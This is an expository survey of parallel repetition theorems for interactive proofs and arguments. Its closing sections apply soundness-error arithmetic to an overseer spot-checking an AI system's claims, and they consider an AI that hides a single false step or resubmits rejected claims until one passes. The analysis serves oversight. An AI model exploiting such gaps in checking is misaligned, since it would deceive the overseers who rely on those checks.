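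The provers' best strategy leaves one pair of neighbours with the same colour, so the verifier catches them with probability 1/(2m). If parallel copies were independent, the provers' chance of winning all k of them would be about 1 − k/(2m) for small k. But Raz found a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − C√k/m for some constant C. For m = 1,001, about 1,400 runs in sequence are enough to halve the provers' chance, while halving it in parallel takes on the order of a million copies. Rao's bound for projection games is therefore the best possible, apart from its constant.

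*An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) relates the √k to a question in geometry. A k-dimensional cube of volume 1 tiles space and has surface area 2k. Some other shapes of volume 1 also tile space, but their surface area grows only in proportion to √k.

The faster rate does hold for projection games in which the two questions are independent of each other, as Barak, Rao and colleagues proved in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games* (2009). The table compares the bounds, where α is a positive constant that can differ from row to row.

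| Two-prover games covered | Value of k copies is at most | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| All | exp(−αε³k/ℓ) | Holenstein |
| Independent questions | exp(−αε²k/ℓ) | Barak and colleagues |
| Projection games | exp(−αε²k) | Rao |
| Projection games with independent questions | exp(−αεk) | Barak and colleagues |

Holenstein did not know whether the exponent 3 could be reduced for games in general, and the odd cycle game shows only that it cannot go below 2.

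All these bounds assume that the provers do not communicate after they receive their questions. If they exchange b bits, their chance of winning increases by a factor of at most 2^b (1,024 for ten bits), because without communicating they could guess those bits and be right with probability 2^−b.

Suruga (2026), in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*, determined how much communication between the provers is needed to prevent the exponential decrease, for games in which every pair of questions has an acceptable pair of answers. Each such game has a critical number of bits per copy, called its zero-error information complexity. If the provers communicate at any fixed rate below it, their chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially. At rates just above it, they can win every copy with a probability that approaches 1. In Feige's game, one bit per copy is enough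 to win every copy with certainty, since prover 1 can tell prover 2 its bit.

### Three or more provers

Verbitsky's bound, which holds for any number of provers, is still the only one that covers every game with three or more. It shrinks extremely slowly as the number of copies grows, because his proof relies on the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Bhangale and colleagues describe this rate using a family of functions that starts with log*, the number of times you must take the logarithm of a number to reach about 1. For a number with almost 20,000 digits, log* is only 5. Later functions in the family grow even more slowly, and the bound on the value is roughly 1 divided by one of them. This proves that the value tends to zero, but it gives almost no information about the value for any realistic number of copies.

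*Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (Mittal, 2025) describes a three-prover game, found by Feige in 1995, that has value 2/3 both in one copy and in three. The verifier sends 1 to one prover and 0 to the other two, and the two that receive 0 must answer with different bits. Since there are only two possible bits, at least two of the three provers give the same answer to 0, so the provers fail for at least one of the three possible pairs.

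A "no-signalling" strategy is any way of producing correlated answers that does not let the provers send each other messages, even if no physical device could carry it out. Holenstein proved that when two provers use such strategies, their probability of winning all copies of a repeated game decreases exponentially. But in Feige's three-prover game, no-signalling provers win all copies with probability 2/3, however many there are. The proof of a general theorem for three provers must therefore use more than the fact that they cannot communicate.

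The best-known obstacle is the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier sends one bit to each of three provers, choosing from the four combinations with an even number of ones, which are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each prover replies with a bit, and the sum of the three replies must be even for 000 and odd for the other combinations.

If the provers always answer 1, the sum is odd and they win three times out of four. To see that they cannot win every time, write a₀ and a₁ for prover 1's answers to questions 0 and 1, and use b and c in the same way for the other two. A perfect strategy would have to meet four conditions:

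- a₀ + b₀ + c₀ is even
- a₀ + b₁ + c₁ is odd
- a₁ + b₀ + c₁ is odd
- a₁ + b₁ + c₀ is odd

If we add all four sums, every answer appears twice, so the total is even. But one even sum and three odd ones would add up to an odd number, so at most three of the four requirements can be met. The value of the game is therefore ¾.

Raz's method does not work here because the questions depend on each other too strongly. In 2017, Irit Dinur, Prahladh Harsha, Rakesh Venkat and Henry Yuen extended it to "connected" games, where one can get from any combination of questions to any other by changing one prover's question at a time. This is impossible in the GHZ game because its questions always contain an even number of ones, and changing a single bit makes that number odd. Dinur and her colleagues suggested that the GHZ game might represent the hardest case of the whole problem.

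Researchers later proved that the value of k copies of the GHZ game falls at least as fast as some power of 1/k. *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) then proved a bound of this kind for every three-prover game whose questions and answers are single bits. In 2023, Mark Braverman, Subhash Khot and Dor Minzer proved that the value of the repeated GHZ game falls exponentially in k.

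Mittal explained in 2025 why a fully general bound would be hard to find. For every q ≥ 3, he describes a game with q provers and no limit on answer length. The value of k copies of this game is exactly the largest fraction of the length-k lists over q symbols that can be chosen without including a combinatorial line. Any bound that holds regardless of answer length would therefore also be a bound for the density Hales–Jewett problem, where mathematicians have made only slow progress. Verbitsky's approach cannot be improved for such games without improving the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Better bounds may still be possible when the answers are short.

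Bhangale and colleagues proved a weak but usable bound for a wide class of games, including all three-prover games that are "pairwise connected". The bound says that the value of k copies is at most 1/(log log ⋯ log k), with a fixed number of logarithms. Each pair of provers has a graph whose points are the questions that either might receive, with two points joined if the verifier might ask both questions together. A game is pairwise connected if all these graphs are connected. For a natural game based on random formulas with d variables, exponential bounds had required somewhat more than d² clauses, while this bound applies with somewhat more than d log d.

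In *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness*, Liu, Lovett and Mittal (2026) studied games that use the four question combinations of the GHZ game. They proved that the value of k copies is at most exp(−k^c) for some constant c above zero, for any set of allowed answers and any verifier rule. This bound is weaker than an exponential decrease if c is below 1, but much stronger than a power of 1/k. They also proved a threshold bound of the same form for the case where the four combinations are equally likely.

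### Exponential decrease for all XOR games

In *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (October 2026), Braverman and Minzer proved that parallel repetition exponentially decreases the value of every XOR game whose value is below 1, for any number of provers. In an XOR game, the verifier adds up all the answers and checks only whether the total matches the one required for those questions. If the answers are bits, it checks whether the total is even or odd, as in the GHZ game.

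Their proof starts from contradictions like the one among the four GHZ conditions. In that argument, prover 1's answers appear in the order a₀, a₀, a₁, a₁, so equal neighbours cancel. Prover 2's appear in the order b₀, b₁, b₀, b₁, and cancel only if we rearrange them. Provers who share entanglement can avoid this kind of contradiction, and so win the GHZ game every time, because their answers come from quantum measurements whose order can matter.

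Braverman and Minzer need a contradiction that requires no rearranging, which they can turn into a series of applications of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic bound on averages of products. Each application eliminates some provers until none are left. The same steps work for k copies at once, and the resulting bound shrinks exponentially with k.

To obtain such a contradiction, they replace each prover with a pair. When the answers are bits, the method works as follows:

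1. The verifier draws questions as in the original game. It also draws a random bit γ for the whole game and a random bit for each pair.
2. Both members of a pair receive the original prover's question. The first also receives the pair's random bit, and the second receives that bit plus γ, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.
3. If γ = 1, the sum of all the answers has to be even or odd as in the original game. If γ = 0, it has to be even.

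Any strategy for the original game also works in the new one if each prover gives the original answer when its extra bit is 1, and answers 0 otherwise. The two answers in a pair then add up to the original answer if γ = 1, and to an even number if γ = 0. The new game is therefore at least as easy as the original, in one copy or many, so any upper bound on its value also applies to the original. But the new game has a perfect quantum strategy only if the original has a perfect ordinary one, which guarantees that the right kind of contradiction exists.

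Braverman and Minzer report that ChatGPT 6 found the relevant literature on quantum games. When they asked it to prove that repetition works for games whose quantum value is below 1, it did so using results from that literature. This led them to the key step for all XOR games.

There is still no useful bound for three-prover games in general, let alone a proof that the decrease is always exponential. Liu and colleagues leave open a full threshold result for GHZ questions that are not equally likely. Braverman and Minzer do not know whether their method can recover the general theorems of Raz and Holenstein for two provers.

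### Provers who share entanglement

Provers who share entangled qubits still cannot send each other messages, but their answers can be more strongly correlated than those of provers without entanglement. The entangled value of a game is the upper limit on their probability of winning. For the GHZ game it is 1, so repetition does not reduce their chance of winning. The question is whether repetition does reduce it when the entangled value is below 1.

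For two-prover XOR games, Richard Cleve, William Slofstra, Falk Unger and Sarvagya Upadhyay had shown by 2008 that the entangled value of k copies equals the value of one copy raised to the kth power. Kempe and Regev (2009) showed in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* that, for games in general, the faster rate fails for entangled provers, as it does for ordinary ones. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that the entangled value of k copies tends to zero for every two-prover game, though the rate he proved is only a power of 1/k.

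In *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, Jain (2026) gives an example of why the classical proof does not carry over to entangled provers. Suppose that, after some copies have succeeded, the provers' shared qubits are in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, with a minus sign on 11 only if both provers received a 1. Each prover's own qubit looks completely random whatever the questions are. By the measure used in the classical proof, neither qubit depends on the other prover's question, so the provers should be able to prepare their qubits separately. But if they could, they would win the CHSH game every time, and even entangled provers can win it at most about 85% of the time.

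On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the decrease is exponential for every two-prover game with an entangled value below 1. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model produced the argument. Finding solutions to all ten problems in the announcement would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives the bound on the entangled value of k copies as

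exp(−αε^13·k/(ε + ln N))

where ε is now 1 minus the entangled value of one copy, N is the number of possible pairs of answers, and α is a fixed positive constant.

Yuen responded the next day in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). He had always intended to return to the problem and had tried GPT 5.5 on it a month earlier without much progress. The new proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and overcomes its limitations with techniques that specialists in operator theory may recognise. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct but did not yet understand why anyone would have thought to try this approach. He was also disappointed by the write-up, which spends many pages on routine preparation and introduces the crucial step without comment. He wrote that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding".

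About two weeks after the announcement, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) reduced the exponent of ε from 13 to 3, the same as in Holenstein's bound for ordinary provers. For ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of copies needed by a factor of ten billion, ignoring constants.

In October, Jain reached the same exponent by a different method that answers part of Yuen's question. Jain tried several ways of measuring how much one prover's share depends on the other's question and showed with small examples why each fails. Some miss the minus sign, while others count links between the questions that were there from the start. Jain then constructed a measure that avoids both problems and also used it to prove a threshold bound. If a verifier allows the provers to fail in a fraction ε/2 of the copies, the probability that entangled provers pass still falls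 exponentially, and the rate still depends on ε³.

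## Provers with limited computing power

With several provers, parallel repetition can fail because no prover sees all the questions. It can also fail with a single prover who sees them all, if the verifier relies on the prover being unable to carry out a very long computation.

An interactive argument is a protocol that only has to be sound against efficient provers, meaning provers whose running time is limited in the same way as the verifier's. Its soundness error s is the highest probability with which an efficient prover can get a false claim accepted. A prover with unlimited computing power may be able to cheat every time. The honest prover has to be efficient too, so it usually starts with some extra information, such as a short written proof or a secret key.

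In *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments*, Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021) give two reasons for accepting this weaker guarantee. Arguments can be more compact than interactive proofs, and many cryptographic tools have only this kind of security. In a commitment scheme, for example, a sender fixes a value but keeps it hidden until later. In many such schemes, a sender with unlimited computing power could reveal a different value from the one originally fixed.

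### Why the game-tree proof is not enough

The game-tree proof for a single prover calculates each node's value by assuming the best possible reply. In an argument, finding that reply may require breaking a code. The tree can then have value 1 even if no efficient prover succeeds more than half the time, so the proof gives a useless bound of 1^k = 1.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam take a more promising approach, which turns a prover who can cheat k copies into one who can cheat a single copy. But the new prover must also be efficient, because otherwise its success would not contradict the soundness error of a single copy.

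The new prover simulates every verifier except the real one. To choose their messages well, it has to look ahead at how the conversation might continue. This is easy for the simulated verifiers, because it knows their coins, but for the real verifier it would have to find coins that fit the messages so far. If the real verifier's coins are private, finding such coins can be as hard as breaking an encryption scheme.

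### A protocol that repetition does not improve

In 1997, Mihir Bellare, Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor showed that parallel repetition can fail completely for arguments. Their counterexample, as Berman and colleagues present it, uses public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Encryption uses random bits, so the same message has many encryptions. Anyone who knows the message and the random bits can check that an encryption is correct.

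The prover is in effect claiming to have the secret key. The version for two copies has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it and sends the result, B.
2. The prover replies with an encrypted bit of its own, C.
3. The verifier reveals b and the random bits it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover reveals its own bit and random bits.

The verifier accepts if the two bits are equal, C is a correct encryption of the prover's bit, and C is different from B.

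An honest prover decrypts B and encrypts the same bit again with new random bits. A prover without the key has to commit to a bit before it learns b. It cannot send B back, because C must differ from B. The encryption scheme must also prevent it from turning B into another encryption of the same bit, a property called non-malleability. Otherwise, it might send that encryption and use what the verifier reveals in step 3 to work out the random bits it needs for step 4. With a suitable scheme, an efficient prover can barely do better than guess, so s is ½ plus at most a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

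Now suppose the verifier runs two copies at once. The prover can pass each encrypted bit across to the other copy:

| Message | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifier sends | B₁, which hides b₁ | B₂, which hides b₂ |
| 2. Prover replies | B₂ | B₁ |
| 3. Verifier reveals | b₁ and its random bits | b₂ and its random bits |
| 4. Prover reveals | b₂ and its random bits | b₁ and its random bits |

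Both copies accept if b₁ = b₂ and both reject otherwise. The prover therefore wins both copies half the time, as in Feige's two-prover game, and the soundness error stays at ½ instead of falling to ¼. The prover does not need to decrypt anything, because the verifier in each copy supplies the answer for the other. This strategy would fail if the copies ran in sequence, because B₂ does not exist during the first run.

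To keep k copies from reducing the error, the protocol requires the prover to send k − 1 encrypted bits whose sum is even if b is 0 and odd if b is 1. A cheating prover can send each verifier the encrypted bits of all the others. Every copy then accepts if the sum of all k hidden bits is even, which happens half the time, and every copy rejects otherwise.

Each of these protocols is built for a particular number of copies, and its messages get longer as that number grows. Krzysztof Pietrzak and Douglas Wikström later constructed a single eight-message protocol whose soundness error stays above a fixed constant for any number of copies that an efficient verifier could run. Both results rest on common cryptographic assumptions.

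### Public coins and three messages

Parallel repetition does reduce the soundness error of public-coin arguments. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's method is efficient only for a fixed number of rounds, because its search time grows exponentially with the number of rounds. *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, by Håstad, Pass and colleagues, gives a faster method. When the real verifier sends a message, the new prover simulates random continuations of all k copies until it finds one in which every copy accepts. It then takes the other verifiers' next messages from that continuation. It can simulate these continuations because a public-coin verifier's future messages are random bits, which anyone can generate. If the original prover passes all k copies one time in 100, about 100 attempts per round are enough on average.

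Chung and Liu showed that this method gives the best possible bound. Let γ be the probability that the original prover passes all k copies, and let η_i be the probability that the new prover convinces the real verifier when it places that verifier in position i. They proved that the product of η₁, …, η_k is at least γ. The average of k probabilities is never less than the kth root of their product, so a new prover that chooses the position at random succeeds with probability at least γ^(1/k). This probability cannot exceed s, so γ is at most s^k, plus a negligible term.

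The negligible term is there because the new prover needs about 1/γ attempts, so it is efficient only if γ is not too small. The term is probably unavoidable in general. In the encryption protocol, for example, a prover who guesses the secret key can pass every copy, however many there are.

Parallel repetition also works for three-message arguments, even with private coins. The prover sends the first and last messages, so after the verifier's only message there are no further verifier messages to predict. The new prover still cannot determine whether the real verifier will accept. An obvious approach is to look for a continuation in which the other k − 1 copies accept, in case the real one does too.

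Chung and Liu describe a prover for which this proof fails. Suppose the prover passes all ten copies 1% of the time and otherwise fails exactly one, chosen at random. When nine particular copies accept, the tenth accepts with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, but the proof requires 0.01^(1/10), or about 63%.

Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Michael Steiner found a way around this in 2005. If the new prover plays one of the ten verifiers itself and ignores that copy's result, it passes the other nine about 11% of the time, far more than the 1.6% (0.01^(9/10)) that the proof requires. Removing copies one by one gives a prover who passes a single copy about 90% of the time. Their proof removes copies until either one is left or the harmful correlations are gone. In the second case, the obvious approach works. Later work extended this to thresholds and obtained the same binomial tail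 as for provers with unlimited computing power.

### Stopping at random

For private-coin arguments with more messages, the designer has to change the protocol before repeating it. In Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, the verifier of an m-round protocol is changed to stop early and accept with probability 1/(2m) in each round. This cannot increase the completeness error. The verifier still reaches the end at least half the time, so its chance of catching a cheating prover falls by at most half. A soundness error of ½ therefore rises to at most ¾, but parallel repetition can now reduce it.

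Berman and colleagues explain how this defeats the attack on the encryption protocol. They use a stopping probability of 1/m, which is ½ for two rounds. In the version for 100 copies, about half of the verifiers stop before sending an encrypted bit, and the prover can replace those bits with its own. But if a verifier stops after sending its encrypted bit and before revealing it, the prover cannot reveal that bit in the other copies, so any verifiers still running will reject. The attack now succeeds with probability below one in a trillion. The prover would do better to guess separately in each copy, which passes one copy with probability 7/8 and all 100 with probability about 1.6 in a million.

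Random stopping also makes the general proof possible. The new prover looks ahead by assuming that the real verifier is about to stop, so it doesn't have to predict that verifier's later messages. This assumption could distort its estimate of the original prover's chance of success. But if stopping would badly hurt the original prover in many of the k positions, at least one of those verifiers would probably stop anyway, and the original prover would rarely succeed. A prover who succeeds reasonably often can therefore have only a few such positions, and the real verifier is unlikely to be in one because its position is chosen at random.

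The disadvantage is the number of copies needed. If we ignore constant factors in the exponent, Haitner's original bound on the soundness error of k copies is s^((1−s)k/m⁴), which Berman and colleagues improved to s^(k/m). For a ten-round protocol with s = 0.9, reducing the error to one in a million takes about 13 million copies under the original bound and about 1,300 under the improved one. A public-coin protocol would need 132.

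Berman and colleagues prove that random stopping cannot do better than s^(k/m) in general. They add meaningless rounds to the end of the encryption protocol, which makes the verifier less likely to stop at the one point that ruins the attack. They left open whether another method could achieve a better rate without adding rounds or relying on unproven assumptions.

### Encrypting the verifier's messages

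Chung and Liu's alternative uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The verifier encrypts each of its messages. The honest prover computes an encrypted reply from the encrypted message, and the verifier decrypts the reply. The two parties in effect run the original protocol, but the prover cannot read the messages.

This also makes it harder to use one copy to cheat in another. Each copy has its own keys, so the prover in the two-copy attack could no longer just send B₁ to the second verifier, who could not decrypt it.

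An efficient prover cannot distinguish the verifier's real messages from encryptions of zero, so the new prover can now look ahead by using encrypted zeros for the real verifier's future messages. It still does not know the real verifier's verdict, so Chung and Liu adapted the method of removing correlated copies. Their soundness error is s^(k/2), which does not depend on the number of rounds. For s = 0.9, reducing the error to one in a million requires 263 copies.

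Berman and colleagues consider this approach highly impractical, because the parties have to carry out every elementary step of the protocol on encrypted data. It also requires access to the protocol's inner workings, and the encrypted version may lose other properties of the original, such as fairness.

### Provers with quantum computers

All these proofs run the cheating prover many times from the same point in the conversation. This may be impossible if the prover has a quantum computer, because measuring a quantum state can change it and nobody can copy an unknown one.

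*Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* addressed this problem in 2025 for public-coin and three-message protocols with classical messages. After each attempt, its method restores the prover to a state with almost the same chance of success. The restored state may differ from the original and still contain information about the question the prover has seen, so the prover could deliberately fail whenever that question came up again. To prevent this, the method sends the prover more dummy questions than it can remember.

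For public-coin protocols with m messages and soundness error s, the resulting bound on the soundness error of k parallel copies falls exponentially with (1 − s)²k/m², so ten times as many messages can require 100 times as many copies for the same bound. The bound for three-message protocols also falls exponentially. Both results extend to verifiers that accept when the number of accepting copies reaches a threshold, but the problem remained open for private-coin protocols with more than three messages.

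In September 2026, Brakerski and colleagues solved this problem for protocols that encrypt the verifier's messages. The soundness error of k encrypted copies is at most s^k plus a negligible term under the all-accept rule, and at most the exact binomial tail plus a negligible term under a threshold rule. These bounds hold for any number of rounds that an efficient verifier can complete, and they improve on earlier results even for provers without quantum computers.

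The proof is easiest to follow for a prover without a quantum computer. After removing correlated copies, the new prover repeatedly runs the original prover in private, with encrypted zeros in place of the real verifier's messages, until the other copies have a suitable result. With a threshold of 74 out of 100, a suitable result is that exactly 73 of the other 99 copies accept, so the real copy decides the outcome. When the real message arrives, the new prover encrypts it repeatedly, with new random bits each time, until the other copies again have a suitable result. Because the encryption hides its contents, the outcome is almost the same as if the new prover had used the real message from the start.

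If the original prover is quantum, the new prover cannot start again once the real conversation is under way. It therefore keeps the random bits for the encryption in a superposition, so that it can undo part of the private run until the encrypted zero is no longer entangled with the original prover's memory. It then replaces the zero with the real message and redoes the steps it undid.

Brakerski and colleagues developed the main ideas without AI. ChatGPT 6 Astra then found a change that tightened the bound, and the researchers realised they could get the same improvement by adapting a method for three-message arguments.

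The theorem assumes that there is a homomorphic encryption scheme that quantum computers cannot break. If the honest prover needs a quantum computer, the scheme must also allow quantum computations on encrypted data. Such schemes exist if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve "learning with errors", the problem of solving linear equations whose results contain small random errors. The verifier must also use a new key in every round, because the proof requires the key for each message to be independent of the earlier conversation.

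Encryption changes the completeness error by at most a negligible amount. But a protocol with perfect completeness may lose it if computing on encrypted data occasionally gives a wrong result.

One application is to claims in QMA, whose proofs are quantum states. Brakerski and colleagues obtain arguments for these claims with short messages, a fixed number of rounds, and negligible completeness and soundness errors. Earlier constructions with negligible soundness error also needed a much stronger assumption, that programs can be securely scrambled to hide how they work without changing what they do.

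## What a few checks tell an overseer

The error bounds for repetition assume that the verifier can run the test as many times as the target error requires. The overseer of an AI system may have time for only a few checks across all of the system's claims. Here the AI is the prover, the overseer is the verifier, and a check is one run of a test with soundness error s. We assume for now that the overseer knows s, uses fresh random bits for every check, and never rejects a true claim that the AI argues for honestly.

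The overseer can use its checks on a single claim, on random steps of one long argument, or on a random sample from many claims. Five passed checks mean something different in each case.

### Several checks of one claim

If s = ½, a false claim passes five checks with probability (½)^5 = 1/32, or 3.1%. If s = 0.1, two checks reduce the error to 1%. But if s = 0.99, a false claim passes five checks 95% of the time, and it takes 459 checks to reduce the error to 1%.

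An overseer also learns less from a few checks if true claims sometimes fail them. With the textbook values c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, a majority vote over five checks is still wrong 21% of the time, for true and false claims alike.

In practice, the overseer may have to estimate s. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that checked the same flawed proof in ten independent runs, rejecting it nine times and missing the error once. If the agent misses this error 10% of the time, two checks would both miss it 1% of the time. But an agent that misses it 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of missing it at most once in ten runs, and two of its checks would both miss it 15% of the time. Ten runs on one proof also don't measure how often the agent misses errors in other proofs, and s has to cover the worst case.

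### Random steps in a long argument

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the overseer can judge any single step without error. If it checks five different steps chosen at random, it misses the false one 95% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, it would have to check 99 different steps.

Spot checks are better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If 20 of the 100 steps are false, five checks miss all of them only 32% of the time. But a dishonest prover needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the "proofs" that 1 = 2 as examples of arguments in which a single error is hard to spot.

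Some proof systems avoid this problem by re-encoding the argument so that any error shows up in many places. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora writes that a reader who examines 300 bits of such a proof will accept an incorrect one with probability 2^−100. The method requires the original proof to be in a formal language, so it does not work for an ordinary argument in English.

### A random sample from many claims

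Suppose an AI has produced thousands of claims. The overseer picks 30 at random and checks each one so thoroughly that no false claim could pass. All 30 pass.

If 10% of the AI's claims were false, a randomly chosen claim would pass with probability 0.9, and all 30 would pass with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. With a higher false rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The overseer can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the false rate is below about 10%. The exact limit is 9.5%, the rate u that solves (1 − u)^30 = 0.05.

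After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation, the "rule of three", to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Five clean trials rule out only failure rates above 45%.

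"95% confidence" means the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the false rate, which could be 9% or zero after 30 passes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that look for harmful outputs. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that produces no harmful output on 520 test prompts has a harm rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in 520 prompts 59% of the time.

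These limits become weaker if a false claim can pass its check. With s = ½, only half of the false claims would fail, so 30 passes would give an upper limit of 19% on the false rate instead of 9.5%. In general, the overseer has to divide the limit by 1 − s. Even so, it learns more about the whole batch by checking 30 claims once each than by checking six claims five times each, which would give a limit of 41%.

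The sample must also be random, and the AI must not know in advance which claims the overseer will pick. Claims with a common source may share an error, so they may not count as separate trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of invoices that use the same supplier's template. If software misreads one, it will probably misread the others, so 30 such invoices may be little more informative than one.

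A limit on the overall rate of false claims may not hold for each kind of claim. For *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and writes up its findings. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall, with 85.5% accuracy for those based on data analysis but only 57.9% for those that interpreted several results together. In a large batch with the same overall accuracy, five randomly chosen statements would all be accurate 32% of the time.

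A clean sample does not prove any claim outside it. If 5% of a batch of 10,000 claims are false, the sample does not show which 500 they are.

The table compares the three ways of using the budget in the case where every check passes. It assumes that the overseer judges individual steps and sampled claims without error.

| Checks | Probability that one false claim passes them all, with s = ½ | Probability of missing one false step in 100 | 95% limit on the false rate in a large batch |
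|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 95% | 45% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 70% | 9.5% |
| 99 | below 1 in 10^29 | 1% | 3.0% |

### How likely an accepted claim is to be false

As with a single run, the probability that an accepted claim is false depends partly on what share of the AI's claims were false to begin with, so it is not the same as the 3.1% error for five checks with s = ½.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. All 800 true claims pass, along with an average of 200/32 = 6.25 false ones, so about 0.8% of the accepted claims are false. If 500 are false, 15.6 of them pass on average, and 3% of the accepted claims are false. If 990 are false, about 31 of them pass along with the ten true claims, so about three-quarters of the accepted claims are false.

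This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule. Let f be the fraction of claims that are false before any checking. After k passes, the probability that a claim is false is

f·s^k / (f·s^k + (1 − f)·c^k)

The numerator is the share of all claims that are false and pass, and the denominator is the share of all claims that pass. The true probability is lower if false claims pass less often than s allows, and higher if honest arguments for true claims sometimes fail, because fewer true claims then pass. For example, with c = 0.9 and one claim in five false, the probability rises from 0.8% to 1.3%.

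The same question came up early in primality testing. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, presented a test in which a composite (non-prime) number passes each check with probability below ¼, so it passes 50 checks with probability below 2^−100. Rabin explained that someone who tests 2^100 numbers this way should expect at most about one wrong answer, and warned against concluding that a number that passes is prime with probability 1 − 2^−100.

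Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988) pointed out in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* that this does not limit the proportion of composite numbers among those that pass. Suppose someone picks odd 300-digit numbers at random until one passes five checks. About one odd 300-digit number in 345 is prime. If every composite number passed each check exactly a quarter of the time, it would pass all five less than 0.1% of the time, but the number they ended up with would still be composite about 25% of the time.

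Rabin's test is much better than this in practice, because most composite numbers almost always fail it. Beauchemin and colleagues used this fact to show that, for large enough random numbers, the probability that an accepted number is composite is below 4^−k. They had to know how the numbers were chosen and how the test performs on typical ones. An overseer may not know how an AI's claims were chosen or how the check performs on typical claims. Without such knowledge, Beauchemin and colleagues argue, the strongest conclusion is that either the claim is true or an event with probability at most s^k has occurred.

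### Retries and large numbers of claims

An error of 3.1% applies to a single attempt. If the AI may resubmit a false claim after each rejection, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − (31/32)^20, or 47%. The overseer can keep this probability down by refusing retries or by running more checks per attempt. With ten checks per attempt instead of five, the probability over 20 attempts falls below 2%.

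The AI can also retry by offering a different answer each time. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes this from repeated checks of one answer. Repeated independent checks make the verdict on that answer more reliable. Submitting new answers until one passes is a search, and every false answer adds another chance that the checks wrongly accept one.

An answer that passes only after many attempts deserves extra suspicion. Suppose half of an AI's problems are easy and half are hard, and it answers the easy ones correctly half the time and the hard ones 1% of the time. It keeps producing new answers to each problem until one passes five checks with s = ½. An answer that passes on the first attempt is false about 8% of the time, but one that passes on the tenth is false about 74% of the time. By the tenth attempt, almost all the easy problems already have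 accepted answers, so a problem that is still open is probably hard, and most accepted answers to hard problems are false.

Experiments have found the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Answers that had taken more attempts were more often false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied AI models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Some programs pass despite subtle bugs. When the researchers included a penalty for accepting these programs, further attempts soon brought smaller benefits and then did more harm than good.

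Even without retries, an AI that makes many claims has many chances to get a false one accepted. If 1,000 claims are false and each gets five checks, about 31 pass on average. To keep the probability of accepting any of them below 1%, the overseer needs 17 checks per claim, because 1,000/2^17 is about 0.8% and 1,000/2^16 is about 1.5%. For a million false claims, 27 checks each are enough.

The number of checks per claim therefore grows slowly, but the total can still be large. False claims usually fail early, so rejecting them takes few checks. Most of the checks go to true claims, each of which has to pass all 17 because the overseer cannot tell in advance which claims are true.

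A false claim can also do more damage if the AI builds on it. *NOVA* (2026) models an AI system that adds accepted results to a collection and uses them to generate new ones. A false result in the collection can lead the system to repeat the error, so counting false acceptances may understate the harm.

### When a 3% error is acceptable

An overseer can often accept a 3% error when mistakes are small and easy to undo. Suppose an AI proposes changes to a program, one in five is bad, and repairing the damage from a bad one takes as much work as 100 checks. With s = ½, four checks per change minimize the average total work of checking and repair. A fifth check would take more work than it saves on average, so the overseer should accept an error of 6%.

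If the loss from a bad change equaled the effort of a million checks, the best number of checks would be 17. That is only 13 more checks for a loss 10,000 times larger, because each check halves the error. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, makes a similar point about actions such as deleting or publishing code. A mistake that does 10,000 times as much damage has the same expected loss if it is 10,000 times less likely. Even a deletion causes a finite loss if there are backups.

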